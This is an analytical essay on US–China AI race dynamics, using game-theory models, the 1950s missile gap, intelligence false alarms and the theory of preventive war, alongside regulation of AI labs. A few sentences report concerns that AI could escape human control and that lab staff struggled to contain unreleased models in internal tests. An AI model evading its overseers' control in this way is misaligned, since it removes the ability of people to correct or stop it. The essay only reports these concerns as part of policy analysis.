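The left side, 16 here, is the benefit of accelerating alone before counting the danger. If *c* is 25 instead of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 51, less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. Restraint is then stable once both countries expect it. Racing is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 35 by accelerating too and only 19 by holding back.

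Abraham and colleagues consider chicken an unrealistic model for AGI. In their model, one accelerating country creates all the danger, and a second adds none by joining the race. They acknowledge that the game would change if two such countries were more dangerous than one. Suppose the danger lowers payoffs by 10 if one country accelerates and by 30 if both do. A country whose rival is already racing would then get 30 by racing and 34 by holding back. Each would want to race only if the other did not, which makes the game chicken. Which of the two games applies therefore depends on how much danger a second reckless project adds.

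Replacing countries with companies makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. When *c* is 25, the two countries could sustain an agreement. A country that comes second still gets 20 from using the winner's technology, but a company that comes second might get nothing. A company may also ignore part of the cost of a disaster, because its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If *B* is zero and the company counts only half of *c*, it gains 20 and loses 12.5 by accelerating alone. Two governments could therefore have good reason to hold back while their companies had good reason to race. This assumes that executives act for their shareholders and give little weight to their own safety, which may be unfair to some of them.

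Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, each country earns a return on its progress so far. This return is *C* when both hold back, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If countries have to stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

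With the numbers in the table, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. Companies are unlikely to meet this condition, because customers tend to move to the company with the better model.

If all the companies held back, they might earn more than if they all raced, since each could spend less on chips. The threat of renewed racing could then deter each of them from speeding up, as it can in RAND's model when players respond to each other's past behaviour. But antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

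A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also makes the United States and China the players. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in the simplest version of the game. Models like these can help show what governments might want, but they predict what will happen only if governments can make their companies comply.

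### American power over AI companies

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly against an AI company. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

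These episodes show that the government has considerable power over what companies release, but its power over what they develop is less clear. Withdrawing a model costs a company revenue, but that alone does not stop the company from training a successor or using the model in its own research.

The administration has also shown little interest in using its power to slow the race. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. The accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but said it was only a start.

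PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to act on the companies' warnings in September, and Congress had still passed no new AI laws by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, suggests this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

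If Washington promised Beijing that American companies would slow down, Chinese officials would have reason to doubt it. The US government removed two models from the market, but it allowed them back within three weeks and then left the companies to supervise themselves. A promise that depends on one administration's use of export controls could also end when that administration leaves office.

### Amodei's plan

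In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress limit AI companies by law. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside each lab. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. The government could also block training or releases.

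Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

A legal waiting period would help with the problem of having several players, because no American company would lose ground to another by obeying it. Competition affects Anthropic too, which has adopted a waiting period of 14 days although its chief executive recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI labs to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market earlier that month.

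At their recent pace, AI time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks and 77% in 90 days. A company that waits alone falls behind by less than that because it can keep working with its older models, but a longer wait still gives its rivals a bigger advantage.

Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices. The Straits Times reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay allowed it to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Companies can therefore slow down somewhat on their own, though six weeks is a small part of a race that has already lasted about four years.

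Other AI leaders support regulation, but they don't all support the same rules. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios there was "no path forward without regulation".

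David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape its rules to suit themselves. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. This is a fair objection to expensive audits, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would hardly affect a small company adapting somebody else's model. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

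Others think Amodei asks for too little. His stated strategy is for Anthropic to stay near the front of the race and use its position to encourage better safety practices elsewhere. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this strategy also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei, though, that a federal law should let states go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

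### How far Chinese companies answer to the state

An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Many Americans assume that Beijing could order such companies to stop, and there is good evidence of its power over them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest in history. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the month before. State-backed investors have since taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of some large technology companies, which can give the state a board seat. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

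But companies sometimes act first and face the consequences later. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although China's internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, the regulator announced an investigation and had Didi's app removed from app stores. It eventually fined the company about $1.2 billion. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how Chinese regulators can leave technology companies alone for years and then crack down suddenly. Such crackdowns frighten other companies, but an AI agreement would need the state to stop violations before they happen.

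China's main rules on generative AI, like the American measures of June 2026, give regulators little control over training. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before publicly offering AI services that could influence opinion, but the rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public.

DeepSeek's choice of chips shows another limit, in this case on official pressure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

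Beijing could probably stop a particular AI company faster than Washington could, and with less risk of being blocked by the courts. It is less clear whether Beijing would know in time that it needed to, because local governments often support promising technology companies and may be slow to report on them. The United States is also less likely to hear about a broken promise, because disputes inside Chinese companies rarely become as public as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

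### Would governments take control?

RAND's assumption could still become true if governments take over AI development once they understand the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. There are precedents. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in 1917, during the First World War, and a 1946 law gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology.

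Two disputes over steel show how much this power can vary. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. Kennedy succeeded with milder measures in April 1962, six months before the Cuban crisis, when U.S. Steel raised its prices and several competitors followed. He denounced them in public, his administration began an antitrust investigation, and the Pentagon moved orders to companies that had not raised their prices. Inland Steel, a smaller producer, refused to raise its prices, and U.S. Steel withdrew its increase within three days.

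Competition helped Kennedy, because a company that kept its prices low could take customers from the others. It would work against a president who wanted AI companies to slow down, because customers would go to whichever company ignored the request. Persuasion would probably not be enough, and the ruling against Truman would give a president good reason to seek a law first.

Aschenbrenner's prediction also requires the stakes to become clear early enough for a government to act. The heads of the leading companies have been asking for limits since September without getting a law, so it may take an event more alarming than their warnings to make a government act.

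A government takeover would leave fewer players and make the race more like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, with two leaders who could each order a stop, though they would not necessarily want to. The American government started its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but continued it after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

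## Progress that rivals cannot see

The Americans did not learn until late 1944 that Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale atomic bomb project. They misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when many believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. An AI rival is even harder to judge, because outsiders can photograph its data centres but not its software.

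### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks the Soviets also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the National Security Archive (2020), American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including these two.

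American analysts then made the opposite mistake. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles ready to fire sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. Analysts lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

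| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

In 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first missile, the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The SS-6 flew well, but it was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. American analysts could monitor the test flights, and they took the continued testing as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely.

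Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the board was on fairly firm ground when it discussed the missile's testing and performance. But he said the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the board would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave numbers anyway because military planners needed them and the threat was too serious to leave out.

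Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing the missiles, which CIA analysts accepted as fact. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of these workers. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the Air Force could still argue that the missiles were there. Parkinson and Potter point out that the armed services' conflicting positions also suited their own interests. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200.

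The U-2 flights ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a plane on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites. Better evidence came from the Corona satellites, which returned their first usable photographs that August. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's great missile programme barely existed. Clearer satellite pictures followed that summer, and in September American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, which showed that the unexplored areas of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

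By then the United States had spent four years hurrying to catch up with a rival it was actually ahead of. Kennedy had used the supposed gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign. The country eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, according to *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech by defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967). He explained that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and admitted that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

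The false belief explains only part of the buildup. Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the gap did not exist. But by then the mistaken estimate had already brought the programmes money and supporters, and the Soviet Union could still have expanded its force later.

### What outsiders can observe

Kent could judge how well a Soviet missile flew but not how many the Soviets had. With AI, by contrast, outsiders can estimate how many chips a rival has but often cannot tell what it has built with them.

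Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, explains in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that computing power is the easiest part of an AI project to track, because data centres are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity. But knowing where the chips are does not reveal who controls them. In 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models in data centres there.

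A country that tests a nuclear weapon leaves physical evidence. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how British and American weather planes used paper filters to collect radioactive particles after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A superintelligent AI would leave no comparable evidence in the air, and even experts who could examine it might take some time to agree that it was superintelligent.

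Hidden progress is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a state has to notice that its rival is close to superintelligence before it can sabotage the project. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, since a breakthrough could come from a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data. Progress may also come in bursts, faster than spies can report it. The work is spread across many companies and sites, with at least a dozen labs developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying can also cause a confrontation, because a government that catches a spy cannot easily tell whether the spy was checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

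The U-2 incident of 1960 supports this last point. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union partly to find out whether the missile gap was real, but the Soviets shot one down, and the incident wrecked a summit between Khrushchev and President Eisenhower two weeks later.

Arnold also expects rivals to mislead each other. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to frighten the United States, but a country that fears sabotage will want to look further behind than it is. Analysts would need to be as suspicious of understated progress as they have learned to be of exaggeration.

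Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. In their view, states will spy on each other and consider sabotage whatever scholars recommend. They think their proposed inspections and warnings would make mistakes less likely, and that governments would have months or years to investigate.

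Abandoning MAIM would not make a Chinese data centre any easier to understand. But the harm caused by a wrong estimate depends partly on what a government plans to do with it. Mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to build too many missiles, which was expensive and alarming but was not a direct attack on anyone. A government committed to sabotage might have attacked Soviet factories. Inspections could reduce this danger, but they are the part of MAIM that states find hardest to agree on.

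### DeepSeek and the distance between the United States and China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was much cheaper to develop than comparable American models, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Arnold cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

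Their surprise had little to do with secrecy. DeepSeek had released a public preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published a detailed report on the underlying model, including how many chips it had used for training. A government can miss a rival's progress by watching the wrong things, and American policy at the time focused mostly on how many chips China could buy.

Released models are still the best basis for comparing the two countries. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, then measures how long Chinese developers take to match each new high score set by an American model.

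If AI progress speeds up, the leading country's advantage can grow even while its rival stays the same number of months behind. When the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind has models with half the leader's time horizon. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, its models have about a quarter of the leader's time horizon.

The estimate also depends on when companies release their work. If American companies held back their best models six months longer than Chinese companies did, the real gap would be thirteen months instead of seven. A secret Chinese project would make the real gap smaller than it looks. Benchmarks cannot correct for either, because outsiders cannot run them on unreleased models.

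### Models that companies keep to themselves

The leading American companies probably have more powerful models than they have released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who told her that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff have struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

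Some of the evidence is public and does not depend on anonymous employees, who may exaggerate. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Like a Soviet test flight, such a result shows the minimum a rival can do. It reveals less about how many copies of the model the company can run, or whether the model is equally good at designing its successor.

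A public release lets a rival test the model for itself, so if companies do stop releasing their best models, foreign governments will lose their most reliable source of information. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be sensible, but it would also force China to rely more on espionage and guesswork.

Even people with access find it hard to measure what a model can do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example from METR, where she works. Its staff could run Claude Opus 4.6 as often as they liked. They estimated that it had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but their 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of AI progress.

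The range was so wide mainly because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. It has since added longer ones, but as Kinniment and colleagues put it in their title, AI capabilities are still "getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work, which a computer cannot mark. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America.

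METR had the same trouble when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to combine it. Chinese analysts know even less, because they can read METR's headline estimate but not most of the evidence behind it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same report to mean that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can fully improve itself. A foreign government that draws this conclusion has no good way to check it.

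### False alarms

Arnold gives an example of how a government might misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is near a decisive lead. It watches an indicator that appears 80% of the time when the rival really is near one, and 10% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near a decisive lead in 50, and the indicator would appear in 40 of them. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950. When the government sees the indicator, the chance that the danger is real is therefore

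40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

After the alarm, the danger is six times as likely as before, but the alarm is still probably false. Although the indicator catches four out of five real cases, real cases are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces more alarms than they do.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more real cases. If the indicator appeared in only 2% of harmless situations, an alarm would mean a 68% chance of danger. If it instead caught every real case but still appeared in 10% of harmless situations, that chance would be only 34%. Governments might therefore learn more from studying how ordinary cloud companies buy chips than from looking for more signs of a secret project.

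The absence of an alarm is also informative if the indicator catches most real cases. Here it would lower the chance of danger from 5% to about 1%. If the indicator caught only 20% of real cases, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance only to 4.5%. The Air Force's case in 1960 relied on this kind of weakness, because failing to find missiles meant little in places where nobody had looked.

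The answer also depends on the starting estimate. An official who began at 1% would put the danger at 7% after the same alarm, while one who began at 20% would put it at 67%. Both would have reasoned correctly, so better intelligence might not settle their disagreement.

Whether to attack also depends on how much harm each choice could do. Suppose that losing to the rival would do 100 units of harm, and that sabotage always works but does 20 units of expected harm because it might start a war. After one alarm, the expected harm from waiting is about 30, so the government does better to attack, even though there is a 70% chance that the project is harmless. If sabotage worked only half the time, the expected harm from attacking would rise to about 35, and waiting would be better.

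The government could also wait for a second, equally reliable and independent indicator. If both raised an alarm, the chance of danger would rise to 77%. If sabotage always worked, a government that attacked only after two alarms would have an expected loss of about 12, compared with 20 if it attacked after the first.

This assumes that the government can safely wait for a second reading. If a rival that really is close has more than about a 42% chance of winning before then, the government does better to attack at once. A slow race leaves time for a second reading. Speeding up the race removes that time and also shortens the longest response lag at which an agreement to hold back can still work. A rival that expects an attack may also want to strike first, and the strength of that temptation depends on how quickly power is shifting.

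The two indicators must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. A big new data centre means more chips, more construction and more electricity, so separate reports of each may be only one piece of evidence. The photographs from Corona and the reports from Penkovsky were more convincing together because they came from different sources and were unlikely to contain the same mistake.

### Would a faster race be safer?

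Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her own chapter of the collection that if uncertainty is this dangerous, it might be better to get through it quickly. The longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a serious mistake. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or where their limits are. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the nuclear powers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

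Kreps thinks faster development could make the world more stable if rivals could also see each other's progress. Companies could publish test results, and governments could track chips and electricity use without inspecting any code. AGI might then help leaders understand how a rival would react to a blockade or a new sanction. Kreps recognises that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it, but she thinks rivals could reveal their progress in small steps.

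Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. Companies cut corners when they are afraid of losing, and he notes that outside testers now often have days or weeks to test a new model, whereas companies once sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He worries that AI could escape human control, and that automated military systems could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. The nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but AI could change the balance between rivals within weeks.

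Kreps gives reasons to expect a shorter uncertain period, while Brundage gives reasons to expect more risk in each month of it. Suppose the period lasts four years, with a 2% chance of a serious crisis each month. The chance of at least one crisis is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. Over two years at the same monthly chance, it would be 38%. But if racing raised the monthly chance to 5%, the two-year figure would be 71%. Halving the period therefore lowers the overall risk only if the monthly risk stays below roughly twice its original level.

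The missile gap supports Kreps's diagnosis better than her remedy. Uncertainty did lead the United States into a race it did not need to run, but building missiles faster did not reveal how many the Soviet Union had. The uncertainty ended because satellites improved.

The truth did not calm everyone down either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and many historians believe he put missiles in Cuba a year later partly to make up for his weakness. Openness shows a trailing country how far behind it is. The Modern War Institute article notes that uncertainty about the nuclear balance can also discourage a first strike, because an attacker cannot be confident that it would work.

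Kreps's argument also depends on the uncertain period having a clear end. If experts would take months or years to agree that AGI had arrived, reaching it sooner would not end the uncertainty about what rivals could do. She also assumed that AGI was still 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since 2025 has been much closer to his timetable. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, there is less to gain from shortening it.

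The editors of the collection think the dispute depends largely on whether competition makes companies and governments less open. Recent evidence mostly suggests that it does. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping its competitors, and the proposal to keep the best models internal would hide more. On the effect of speed, Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who endorsed Amodei's warning in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". However, Anthropic delayed its next training run to improve its security.

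Companies could provide better evidence by reporting how long they test each model and how many serious incidents occur, which would show whether the monthly risk rises faster than the pace of development. Governments could also record what they expect a rival's next model to do and check those forecasts when it is released. The analysts of 1957 waited almost four years to learn how wrong they were. AI companies release new models every few months, so an intelligence agency could learn much sooner whether its forecasts were getting better or worse, at least for the models that companies still choose to release.

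## How fast power shifts and the temptation to attack first

Better intelligence would prevent some attacks, but a government might attack a rival even if it knew exactly how strong the rival was. It may expect the rival to be much stronger in a few years and see no way to hold the rival to a promise of restraint. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The temptation to launch one depends largely on how fast power is shifting, so a slow AI race should be safer in this respect than a fast one.

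### The commitment problem

War is a wasteful way to settle a dispute. Suppose two states both want a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, but would lose 20 in the fighting whether it wins or loses. Each can therefore expect a net gain of 30 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway.

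One reason states fight is that they hide their strength or bluff about it, so one side demands more than the other will give. Another is the commitment problem: states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, and a declining state would like to accept. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

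In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more certain about what he wanted and therefore more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. If bluffing causes wars, they should instead become less likely as each side learns about the other.

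### How fast is too fast

A simple model shows how the speed of a power shift affects the decision to fight. Suppose two states share a flow of benefits worth 1 per period, such as the income from a disputed territory. The declining state would win a war with probability *d*, at a one-time cost of *c*. The winner keeps the whole flow permanently. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 received next period. If δ is 0.9, a permanent flow of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

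If the declining state fights now, it can expect

*d*(now)/(1 − δ) − *c*.

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it this period is the whole flow, which is 1. Next period, the rising state will offer only just enough to make war not worth fighting, so the declining state will get no more than a war would bring it then. The best it can expect from peace is therefore

1 + δ[*d*(next)/(1 − δ) − *c*].

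War follows if fighting now is worth more. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

*d*(now) − δ*d*(next) > (1 − δ)(1 + (1 − δ)*c*).

If δ is 0.9 and *c* is 2, the right side is 0.12. The table shows what happens if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 30% in equal steps. The left side is largest at the first step, so two states that get past that step stay at peace.

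| Periods the fall takes | Left side at the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | War |
| 2 | 0.14 | War |
| 3 | 0.11 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.07 | Peace |

If the declining state's power falls in one period, war now is worth 3 to it, and waiting is worth at most 1.9. If the fall takes ten periods, war next period would still be worth 2.8, and the rising state can make up the difference by handing over 0.48 of this period's flow. The rising state keeps making such payments, each slightly smaller than the last. After power stops shifting, the declining state gets only 0.1 per period. It has lost most of what it had, but it would never have done better by fighting.

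A race that speeds up can stay peaceful for some time and then become dangerous. Suppose a declining state's chance of winning falls by 1 percentage point in the first period, and the fall doubles in each period after that. The state would keep the peace for four periods and attack in the fifth, when its chance was about to drop from 35% to 19%.

### What the result depends on

The condition has the same form as one in Powell's article, where the rising state also makes all the offers and war has a one-off cost. The threshold depends heavily on that bargaining rule, which gives the rising state everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state could make the offers next period, it would have to leave its rival only what the rival could get from a war. If war costs the rising state 2 as well, this change raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.48. The declining state would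 then fight only if its chance of winning were about to fall from 50% to roughly 2%, so a sudden fall to 30% would not cause a war.

Slowness keeps the peace only among states that are not too concerned about the distant future. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold in the original model drops to about 0.01, and even the fall over ten periods leads to war. A generous concession this period does less to satisfy a patient state, because it cares more about what it will lose in the long run. Krainin (2015) similarly showed that relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay.

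Part of this effect comes from treating the losses from war as a fixed amount, which a patient state considers small compared with an endless flow of benefits. Powell thinks it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a share of everything at stake. If it destroyed a fifth, and the declining state made the offers, even very patient states would fight only over a sudden fall of more than 25 percentage points.

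In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that shifts this large may seem implausible. A state that is falling behind can offset part of the change by spending more on its armed forces. He also notes that the best statistical evidence for the theory comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power try to lock in their policies. We can learn little from this about how nuclear powers behave.

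A slow race can also lead to war because of its running costs. Powell observes that a state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If deterrence costs 0.3 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, its total cost has a present value of 3. A war that cost 2 and was certain to end the threat would be cheaper. In the commitment problem, by contrast, the danger comes from how fast power shifts.

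### Arming in secret

In the cases so far, power shifts regardless of what either state does. But a government chooses whether to build a bomb, and it may decide not to if it expects an attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a declining state can see its rival arming, and would rather attack than let it finish, the rival has no reason to start. War becomes possible when the declining state sees only part of what its rival is doing. The rival may then arm and hope to escape notice, and the declining state may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

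The chance of detection needed to deter a rival depends on what it could win. Suppose that arming successfully is worth *G*, an attack would cost the rival *A*, and discovery, which has probability *s*, always leads to an attack. Arming pays if (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *sA*, which is true when

*s* < *G* / (*G* + *A*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, an even chance of discovery is enough to deter the rival. If the gain is nine times the loss, discovery has to be 90% likely.

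Deterrence looks difficult because a government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance would see *G* as very large, and because AI progress is hard to detect. The main counterargument is that an attack by a nuclear power might also make *A* very large.

### Attacks on AI projects

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies the theory of preventive war to AGI and sets out the variables that make an attack more or less tempting. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the paper's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead.

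These beliefs closely match the condition for war. A decisive advantage means a large fall in *d*, and rapid change means the fall happens before the two sides can bargain again. How long the lead lasts matters just as much. In the example above, a sudden fall from 50% to 30% causes a war if it is permanent. If the declining state expected to recover to 50% one period later, waiting would be worth up to 3.4 and fighting only 3, so it would keep the peace. A country that thinks it can copy a rival's AI within months therefore has much less reason to attack.

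RAND's published version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The commitment problem may explain this difference. A state with a monopoly has much to lose when a rival catches up, and its AI might make an attack easier, whereas a state that is behind has to attack a rival that may already be stronger.

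If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader may be more tempted to attack once it has won, whereas MAIM is usually discussed as a way for a trailing state to stop the leader. Nobody could enforce a promise to share the benefits of AGI after the leader's monopoly was secure.

Import AI also describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become might help them prepare, but it could also give them the beliefs that make an attack most likely.

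### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon, who described the commitment problem thirty years earlier, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to give one nuclear power a decisive military advantage over another. In the model's terms, *d* would hardly fall, at least for a war of conquest.

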